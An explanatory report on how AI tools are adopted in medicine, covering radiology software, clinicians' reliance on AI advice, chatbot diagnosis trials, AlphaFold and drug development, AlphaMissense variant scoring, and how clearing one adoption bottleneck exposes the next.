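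Suppose a tool's result takes a radiologist 10 seconds to check, and the tool saves two minutes on the one scan in twenty where it finds something. Over twenty scans, the radiologist spends 200 seconds checking results and saves 120, so the tool makes the work slower. It might still be worth having if it catches a disease the radiologist would have missed. Showing all the results on one screen would cut the checking time. At five seconds per scan, the tool would save a net 20 seconds over twenty scans.

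Broader products avoid some of this. The software in LungIMPACT looks for 29 kinds of abnormality, so a radiologist doesn't need a separate tool for each, but patients in the trial still had to wait for their CTs.

### Faster scans, more scans

When reading gets faster, doctors may order more scans, as happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CTs within a year. In departments that went digital, the median wait for an inpatient's X-ray report fell from 84 hours to 35.

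A doctor who must choose a treatment within two days can use a scan report that takes 35 hours but not one that takes 84. So shorter waits make scans worth ordering for more patients, just as a lower price would. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, mostly because each doctor visit led to more imaging. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when use increases enough to outweigh a gain in efficiency.

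Whether the growth in scans outweighed the gain in reading speed depends on the kind of scan. A department doing 60% more scans would need about 26% more of its radiologists' time if they worked 27% faster, but about 19% less if they worked 98% faster. These figures are rough because they combine one Canadian hospital's productivity with American demand. Digitisation also did not cause all of the 60% increase, because scanners themselves were improving.

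More scanning can be good for patients. Whole-body CTs, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common as they got faster. But other scans reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests, so the number of scans is a poor measure of benefit. And if the time saved is used for extra scans, patients already in the queue may wait as long as before.

In England, demand for scans is rising and the NHS is trying to increase supply. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) reports that hospitals and community centres gained 125 CT and MRI scanners in the two years to March 2026. Most went to the community centres, which carried out a million more scans a year as a result.

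AI is also helping here by producing clear MRI images from less data, which shortens each scan. Services using the software fit in 14% more scans on average. Installing it on every compatible machine would allow up to 162,000 more scans a year, about a sixth of the number the community centres added. Unlike moving an X-ray up the reading queue, this allows more patients to be scanned, though radiologists will then have to read the extra scans.

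## How clinicians and patients use, ignore or over-trust AI advice

A radiologist using accurate software can do worse than the software would alone. The radiologist may give its advice too little weight, or may stop looking because the software has marked nothing. Chatbots also depend on what the user types, and a patient may leave out an important symptom. For an assistive tool, these losses are part of the validation gap, so using the tool on more scans will not recover them.

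### Too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, or both.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18%. The advice improved their accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did become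 more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI lacked.

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their opinions:

log(odds after advice) = d × log(odds before advice) + b × log(AI factor)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's evidence would multiply the odds of disease. A perfect reasoner would give the AI factor (b) and their own assessment (d) a weight of 1 each, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own. The radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 but the AI factor only 0.26, which is far too low. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its evidence came from the same X-ray.

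Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's estimate, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. The right answer is 50% if that estimate is based on entirely new evidence, but still 20% if it is based only on the same shadow. A radiologist with a b of 0.26 (and, for simplicity, a d of 1) will say 26% in both cases, which is much too low in the first and too high in the second.

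The radiologists did worse because they counted the same evidence twice. Underweighting the AI's advice could not have caused this alone, since even a small adjustment toward the right answer is an improvement.

Radiologists might learn to use AI advice better with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This may mean they had learned when to trust the software, but it could also mean they had stopped checking its results. Patient mortality did not change, which fits either explanation.

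### When the software marks nothing

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, for example by missing a problem because no alarm went off. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found signs of it with ImageChecker, an early program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The study used 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 that the program had missed. Twenty readers saw the program's marks, and 19 others read the same mammograms without them.

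| Cancers in the test | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The 25-point difference on unmarked cancers probably overstates the effect. Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers at random, and they recruited the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done. The readers who saw the program's marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks are unlikely to have misled them. That difference could be due to chance, but these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

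Readers also had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. ImageChecker put about two marks on the average case, so a mammogram with none was more likely to be normal. The readers who saw marks had all taken part in an earlier trial in which the program missed about 30% of cancers and its marks made no overall difference to accuracy. Nobody told them that it would miss two-thirds this time. Radiologists may be in the same position if their software does worse on their hospital's scanners than in the manufacturer's tests.

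### What doctors and patients tell chatbots

Doctors did not gain much from early chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

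The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors could prompt it however they liked. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used such a model at most once. Poor prompting may therefore explain part of the shortfall, and reluctance to accept the answers may explain the rest, but the trial did not separate the two. The size of GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it is also uncertain. It rests on three attempts at six cases, and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

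GPT-4 was more useful for deciding how to manage a patient's care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial with 92 doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

Members of the public did worse with chatbots than without them in one important respect. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what care they would seek and which conditions they suspected. Some participants used one of three chatbots from 2024, and the others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

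Given the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the group without chatbots did better. Choosing the right kind of care matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and every group chose correctly only about 43% of the time.

In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and their failure to name one in the rest accounts for 26 of the 60 missing points. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user began with only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later.

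The other 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

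The participants were acting out a written description. Real patients might report their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to. Still, a developer who saw only the 94.9% figure would have badly misjudged the product.

### Do newer models help?

In a trial with GPT-5, a later model though no longer the newest, 97 doctors tried to diagnose difficult kidney cases (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*). Doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who didn't. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

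All the doctors saw the same prepared suggestions and didn't have to write prompts, so the remaining 20-point gap cannot come from facts they left out of a prompt. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and doctors corrected only 85 of those answers. The comparison overstates GPT-5's value as an assistant, because the doctors without it had no other reference sources, while those without AI in Goh's trial did.

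A better model can help doctors more and still widen the gap between them and it. Suppose doctors get 40% of cases right, and a model gets all of those right plus another 30%. If doctors accept half of its corrections, they reach 55%, which is 15 points behind the model. Now suppose a better model gets 90% right. Doctors who still accept half the corrections reach 65%, but they are 25 points behind. In general,

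gap = share of corrections rejected × share of cases that only the model gets right.

Doctors may of course accept more corrections as they come to trust a better model, as the radiologists looking for lung clots did.

Better interfaces also seem to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) customised GPT-4 to work through cases with doctors. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% and 82% with two versions of this setup and 75% with ordinary resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 90%. Doctors using the customised model were therefore 5 to 8 points behind GPT-4 alone, compared with 16 points in Goh's trial, which also used GPT-4. The cases and participants may have differed, so the interface may not explain all of the improvement.

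*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that doctors were more accurate with a model's advice than without it, but that the format of the advice had a large effect. The model's standard answer added 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Bentegeac and colleagues also point to training. They cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed to this large gain.

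### Losing the habit of looking

Using AI might also make doctors worse when they work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, that figure was 22.4% for the colonoscopies they did without the software. The centres still had the software during this period, but whether doctors used it depended on the date.

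The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems too short to lose that much skill. If the effect is real, they more likely got used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, cites an eye-tracking study that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used such software.

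But the effect may not be real. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in age and sex between the patients before and after, but other differences may remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

If exposure to AI does make doctors worse when they work without it, some trials will have overestimated its benefits. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Some of that eight-point difference could come from comparison groups whose doctors had already grown used to the software. Estimating how much would require checking which doctors in each trial had used it before.

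In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. The 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting improvement, because some of the seven did only a few colonoscopies in the final phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the software was introduced.

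This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than before, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Changing who does what

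One obvious precaution is to have doctors look at a scan before they see the software's advice. Just telling them to do so may not achieve much, because the readers in the 2004 mammography study had been given that instruction. The doctors in the GPT-5 trial had to commit to an answer first, and only one of their 69 initially correct answers turned into a wrong one. But GPT-5 was probably right in most of those cases, so few doctors had bad advice to resist. Committing first may also make doctors reluctant to abandon a wrong answer.

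The Swedish MASAI trial changed how radiologists worked by using software to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. The trial doesn't show how much of the increase in cancers found came from this sorting and how much from the software's marks on suspicious areas, but it is far stronger evidence than any of the experiments with written cases.

The more radical option is to let the AI read some X-rays without a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to calculate who should check each X-ray for cloudy patches in the lungs. The AI would take the cases where it was confident, and radiologists many of the rest. If missing a diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss were extremely expensive, radiologists should see only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's estimate. The split that minimised errors would also save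 $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs.

Radiologists and the AI each have information that the other lacks, and Agarwal and colleagues see large potential gains in combining the two. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85. Ideal use of its estimates together with the radiologists' own would have raised that to 0.88, higher than the AUC of 86% of the radiologists. If radiologists could combine the information perfectly, the calculation would assign them many more cases to read with the AI's help. Better training would therefore weaken the case for keeping radiologists and AI apart.

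No hospital has tested this split in a trial. The calculation covers one finding at a time, and most of the saving disappears if a radiologist has to open the X-ray to look for something else. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI found hard. And the AI's confidence has to mean the same thing at a new hospital as it did in the test, a condition Epic's sepsis scores did not meet. Vara's autonomous reporting of clearly normal mammograms follows the same principle and depends on the same condition.

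Patients using a chatbot can't hand the case over in this way, because only they know their symptoms. Bean and colleagues suggest that a medical chatbot needs to draw out the facts as a doctor does. Developers will need to test it with real people to find out whether it succeeds. When the researchers replaced their participants with simulated patients, 60.7% of the answers named a relevant condition, and the results didn't indicate which problems real people would find difficult.

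## Why protein prediction tools reached laboratories quickly and clinics slowly

AlphaFold avoided most of the obstacles that have slowed scan-reading software. A biologist doesn't need a regulator's permission to look up a protein's predicted shape, DeepMind charges nothing for the predictions, and a wrong one usually wastes an experiment rather than harming a patient. But anyone who uses the predictions to develop a medicine or diagnose a patient needs a lot of other evidence.

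### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence, which laboratories can read cheaply from DNA. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, the amino acids there are probably close together in the folded protein. The model uses many such clues to predict where each part of the protein sits in space.

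*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a contest that gave biologists a good way to measure progress. Every two years, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. A team's score is roughly the percentage of amino acids it places close enough to the correct position, and the judges treat 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners rarely scored above 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

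AlphaFold 2 also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for the position of each amino acid. In tests on structures the model had not seen, higher scores corresponded to greater accuracy, so biologists can tell which parts of a prediction to trust. Low scores often mark flexible loops that have no single shape. A protein's sequence is the same in every laboratory, while medical scans vary with the machine and the patients. AlphaFold has therefore largely avoided the validation gap that affects imaging software, at least when biologists use it to predict a protein's overall shape.

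AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule such as a drug.

### How quickly biologists took it up

In July 2021 DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 and predictions for 365,000 proteins, including almost all human ones. A year later the free database had more than 200 million, though it leaves out viral proteins for safety reasons. By November 2025 over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used it, according to *AlphaFold*, DeepMind's review of the first five years (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025).

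That figure includes people who looked up one protein and never came back. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, followed citations instead. They linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, directly or through a chain of other papers, and estimated that 218,000 used elements of it in their methods. The number of new papers was still growing every month, while growth had levelled off for other recent advances in the field. The study was an independent assessment, but Innovation Growth Lab, the research group that carried it out, acknowledges support from DeepMind. A paper may cite work that used AlphaFold without relying on AlphaFold itself, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that their method probably overestimates everyday use. Even a figure several times smaller would be large for a tool released in 2021.

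It is harder to tell how much AlphaFold has increased scientific output. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on it submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures to the main public database. Yet Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after 2021. These findings can both be true if the most productive biologists were also the quickest to adopt AlphaFold. The 45% to 49% figure should therefore not be taken as the increase AlphaFold caused.

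AlphaFold changed how X-ray crystallographers determine protein structures. They need a rough model of the protein to interpret their measurements, and they used to base it on a similar protein whose structure was already known. When no similar protein has a known structure, they now start from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on other kinds of protein research. Only 8% of roughly 570,000 important proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the rest it was often the first good picture of the protein. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, papers about proteins without one should have increased faster. They increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about proteins that already had one, and by 35% to 40% in 2024.

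One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team had found that fertilisation requires a certain protein on the egg, but didn't know how that protein recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that attaches to the egg, and further experiments supported the idea.

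AlphaFold looks underused only in clinical work, where the figures are much smaller. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could link it to only about 6,000 clinical articles. Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical work, but researchers who used it saw no similar increase in clinical citations across all their work. DeepMind reports that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research is about understanding disease. Using medical subject headings, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put the share at 9.4% for papers that cite AlphaFold directly and 14.8% for those that cite it indirectly, compared with about 24% for structural biology overall.

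Hill and Stein measured how often researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in developing a drug. They found no increase in these experiments for proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. But their estimate is imprecise, and the data leave out most of drug companies' private work, so they may have missed an increase.

If AlphaFold really did not increase drug development, one possible reason is that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this, because an American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein think it more likely that too little is known about the proteins whose structures AlphaFold newly predicted. Before AlphaFold, biologists had written at least nine times as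 many papers about the average protein with a solved structure as about the average protein without one. A drug company has little reason to test molecules against a protein if nobody knows what it does.

### What a medicine needs besides a structure

Saquinavir, an early HIV drug that Hill and Stein use as an example, shows where a protein's structure helps in drug development. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to multiply. Researchers first established that viruses with a disabled protease could not infect cells, which made the enzyme a *valid target*, meaning that blocking it should help patients. In 1989 structural biologists solved the protease's structure and found a well-defined pocket, and chemists designed molecules to fit into it. Candidates then went through safety studies and human trials, and the FDA approved saquinavir in 1995. Going from structure to approval took six years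 instead of the usual 10 to 15 because regulators had shortened their reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic.

AlphaFold could have predicted the enzyme's structure, sparing researchers the work of solving it, but could not have shown that the virus depends on the enzyme. It would also have given chemists less help in designing the drug than one might expect. Henderson's *AlphaFold in drug discovery* explains that AlphaFold 2 predicts a single shape for a protein by itself, although many proteins switch between shapes and change again when a drug binds. Small errors in the pocket where the drug binds matter a great deal to a chemist deciding which molecule to make next, even when the rest of the structure is right. Drug designers therefore start from predictions and usually confirm the details by experiment.

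AlphaFold 3 predicts the drug and the protein together, which helps when the protein barely moves. It does much worse when parts of the protein shift by more than about 5 ångströms, or half a billionth of a metre. According to Henderson, these are often the cases where chemists most need help.

Chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule binds, since a drug that falls off its target too easily won't do much. Isomorphic Labs acknowledged in a February 2026 post, *The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine unlocks a new frontier beyond AlphaFold*, that understanding structures "alone was not sufficient" for designing drugs by computer. The company reports that its newer system predicts binding strength better than the best physics-based methods and is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest structures. If so, some of AlphaFold's apparently unused capability was missing,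 and Isomorphic had to build it.

A molecule that binds tightly to the right target can still fail as a drug. The gut may not absorb it, the liver may break it down within minutes, or it may damage the heart. Researchers study these risks in animals, partly to choose a dose that is safe to try in people. Only trials in patients can show whether the drug makes them better.

### How much of the twelve years is discovery

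Human trials have three main phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures from the FDA:

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

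Multiplying the shares gives

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30 ≈ 6% to 7%.

*Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the failure rate in trials at 90%. The two estimates would agree if about 43% of drugs passed Phase 3. Together, they imply that a company has to put 10 to 17 drugs into trials for each one that reaches patients.

Now suppose that a drug takes 12 years from the first idea to approval, and that AI makes discovery instantaneous. If discovery normally takes *d* years, the share of the path that remains is

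(12 − *d*) / 12.

Estimates of *d* vary depending on where one draws the line between discovery and safety testing. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune that AI could eventually take five years off discovery but that nobody can skip the safety trials. Eight years remain if *d* = 4 (67% of the total), seven if *d* = 5 (58%), and six if *d* = 6 (50%). The chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* page. Removing four years of discovery and leaving everything else unchanged would give about the same result.

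AlphaFold by itself saves much less time. If finding a structure would have taken a laboratory one year, and the rest of the project had to wait for it, an immediate prediction shortens the project from 12 years to 11. It saves no time if the structure was already known, as it was for many popular drug targets.

If developing a drug takes 12 years, a company that began a project when AlphaFold was released in July 2021 would win approval in 2033. Even if it had found a perfect molecule that day, the seven years of work that follow would take it to 2028. The absence of an AlphaFold-based drug in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about whether AlphaFold will help medicine in the long run.

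Fewer failed trials could be worth more than faster discovery. If better choices of target raised the Phase 2 pass rate from 33% to 66%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Instant discovery would give companies more molecules to test, but each would still need its own expensive trials. Choosing the right target depends on knowing what causes a disease, and knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of that.

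### The record so far

Isomorphic Labs is the company most closely tied to AlphaFold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded it in 2021 to develop medicines using the technology, and Demis Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind. Hassabis had said its first drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

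On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised $5 billion. The announcement reported positive results from laboratory and animal studies, "setting the stage for clinical entry", and Hassabis spoke of driving the company's first programmes towards trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). So with six weeks of the year left, the company was still preparing for trials. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) notes that it had raised another $2.1 billion in May. Including the $600 million it raised in 2025, the total is $7.7 billion, so a lack of money is clearly not what is holding it up. Large drug companies also remain interested. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reported on 23 November that MSD would combine its own data with Isomorphic's system to search for cancer drugs.

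A one-year delay suggests that laboratory and animal work takes a long time even for the people who know AlphaFold best. Such delays are ordinary in this industry and don't mean the technology has failed.

Other companies have AI drugs in trials, though few so far. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that these drugs have tended to do better than conventional ones in Phase 1 but may not keep that advantage. There is good reason to expect this, because Phase 1 mostly tests a molecule's safety, which better design can improve, while Phase 2 tests whether the target matters in the disease. Some AI drugs have already failed, including a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

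Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs, is a more encouraging case. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports its Phase 2a trial, an early test in 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less.

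That is a promising result in a disease where doctors usually hope only to slow the decline. But each group had just 17 or 18 patients, the trial's main purpose was to check safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. A larger trial has begun. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported its launch in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose.

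Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closest to the market. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, tested it against Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), an approved pill that acts on the same protein. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), by Stein Gold, who led the trial, reports nearly the same figures, 36.5% and 13.9%. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

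If zasocitinib is approved, journalists will probably call it the first approved AI drug, but that label is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, which chemists have used for decades. According to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, AI can help find a target, design a molecule or predict how it will behave, and there is no agreement on how much of this a drug needs to qualify. A strict definition would exclude zasocitinib, while a loose one would include many drugs developed with some machine learning.

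Neither drug is much of a test of AlphaFold, but each tests another use of computers in drug discovery. Sotyktu had already shown that zasocitinib's target matters in psoriasis, so zasocitinib's approval would be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but little evidence about whether AI can find new targets. Rentosertib's trial is a better test of that, because Insilico chose the drug's target with AI.

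### Scoring gene variants

Diagnosis seems to be a faster way for AlphaFold's technology to reach patients than drug development, because a test result doesn't have to go through ten years of trials. DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, assesses *missense variants*, single-letter changes in a gene that swap one amino acid for another. Everyone has thousands of them, and nearly all are harmless. When a child has an unexplained disease, geneticists have to work out whether one of these variants is the cause.

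In *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*, Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the tool by adapting AlphaFold and training it further on variants in humans and other primates. They treated common variants as harmless, since natural selection tends to remove harmful ones, and used unobserved variants as stand-ins for harmful ones. AlphaMissense gives each variant a score from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean the variant is more likely to cause disease. The researchers scored all 71 million possible missense variants in human proteins and classed 32% as likely harmful, 57% as likely harmless and 11% as uncertain. They set the cut-offs so that about 90% of these labels would be right, judging by variants that experts had already classified.

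A doctor can't diagnose a patient from the label alone. American professional guidelines from 2015, which laboratories in many countries follow, require geneticists to combine several kinds of evidence, such as how rare the variant is, whether it is inherited along with the disease in the family and what it does in laboratory experiments. Geneticists rate each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. *Modeling the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines as a Bayesian classification framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) assigns numbers to these ratings. Supporting evidence multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by about 2.1, moderate evidence by 4.3 and strong evidence by 18.7.

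Suppose a variant starts with a 10% chance of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. A laboratory can report it as "likely pathogenic" only if that chance rises to at least 90%.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One supporting piece | 2.1 | 19% |
| One strong piece | 18.7 | 68% |
| One strong and one moderate piece | 81 | 90% |

Under the 2015 guidelines, a computer prediction could count only as supporting evidence. Geneticists have since relaxed this for calibrated tools, meaning those tested on variants of known effect to establish how much a given score should change the odds that a variant is harmful. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) calibrated AlphaMissense and found that scores of 0.990 or higher should count as strong evidence of harm. But a score must reach 0.792 to count as evidence of harm at all, while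 DeepMind applies the label "likely pathogenic" from 0.564. A variant that scores 0.7 therefore gets that label, but the score adds no weight towards a harmful classification in the clinic.

In this example, even a perfect score of 1 leaves the variant at 68%, well short of the 90% a laboratory needs. The arithmetic seems to me to justify this caution, and there are two further reasons for it.

The score describes only the protein, and a variant that damages a protein may have nothing to do with the child's disease. The guidelines also already count a variant's rarity separately, and AlphaMissense learned from which variants are common and which are absent. A geneticist who gave full weight to both the score and the rarity would count some evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's reading of an X-ray they had already seen.

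The missing evidence often has to come from people. If a child's healthy parents don't carry the variant, it is new in the child and much more likely to be the cause of the disease, but a laboratory can learn this only by testing the parents. In the meantime, geneticists can use AlphaMissense to decide which of a patient's thousands of variants to examine first, without relying on its score to settle the diagnosis.

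## What happens when a bottleneck clears

A *bottleneck* is the condition, such as approval, payment or staff time, that limits how much an AI system is used at a given moment. When one clears, another often takes its place, so use rises mostly by as much as the next one allows. A hospital with a fast X-ray report still needs a free CT scanner, and a geneticist with a perfect AlphaMissense score may still need the parents' DNA.

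### The lowest limit

Suppose four conditions limit how many of a country's scans radiologists read with AI. Regulators have approved software for 10% of scans, and insurers pay for it on 30%. Hospitals have the systems and staff to run it on 35%, and the evidence is good enough to convince a careful doctor on 60%. Then

use = lowest of (10%, 30%, 35%, 60%) = 10%.

If regulators now approve software for every scan, use rises to 30% and no further.

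| Limits cleared | Use | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Approval | 30% | 20 |
| Approval and payment | 35% | 5 |
| Approval, payment and workflow | 60% | 25 |

When the lowest limit clears, use rises only to the next lowest. The order in which limits clear also matters. If insurers started paying for every scan while approval still limited use to 10%, use would stay at 10%, and insurers might wrongly conclude that money made no difference. A better model might raise the evidence limit from 60% to 80%, but use would still be 10%. An adoption gap can therefore grow while everybody is working hard on the technology.

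A large jump therefore requires either one limit far below all the others or several limits that clear together. If approval, payment and workflow all cleared in the same year, use would rise from 10% to 60%. That might count as a *sudden jump*, a large rise over a period too short for institutions to adjust. But the formula gives only the size of a rise, so its speed has to be estimated separately.

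It also assumes that the approved 10% of scans all fall within the 30% that insurers pay for, and that the other limits overlap in the same way. If the limits were independent, radiologists could use AI on only 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.63% of scans. Approving everything would increase that tenfold to 6.3%, a rise of less than six percentage points. Real limits probably overlap substantially, since insurers rarely pay for unapproved software, but the lowest limit is still only an upper bound on use.

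### O-rings and weak links

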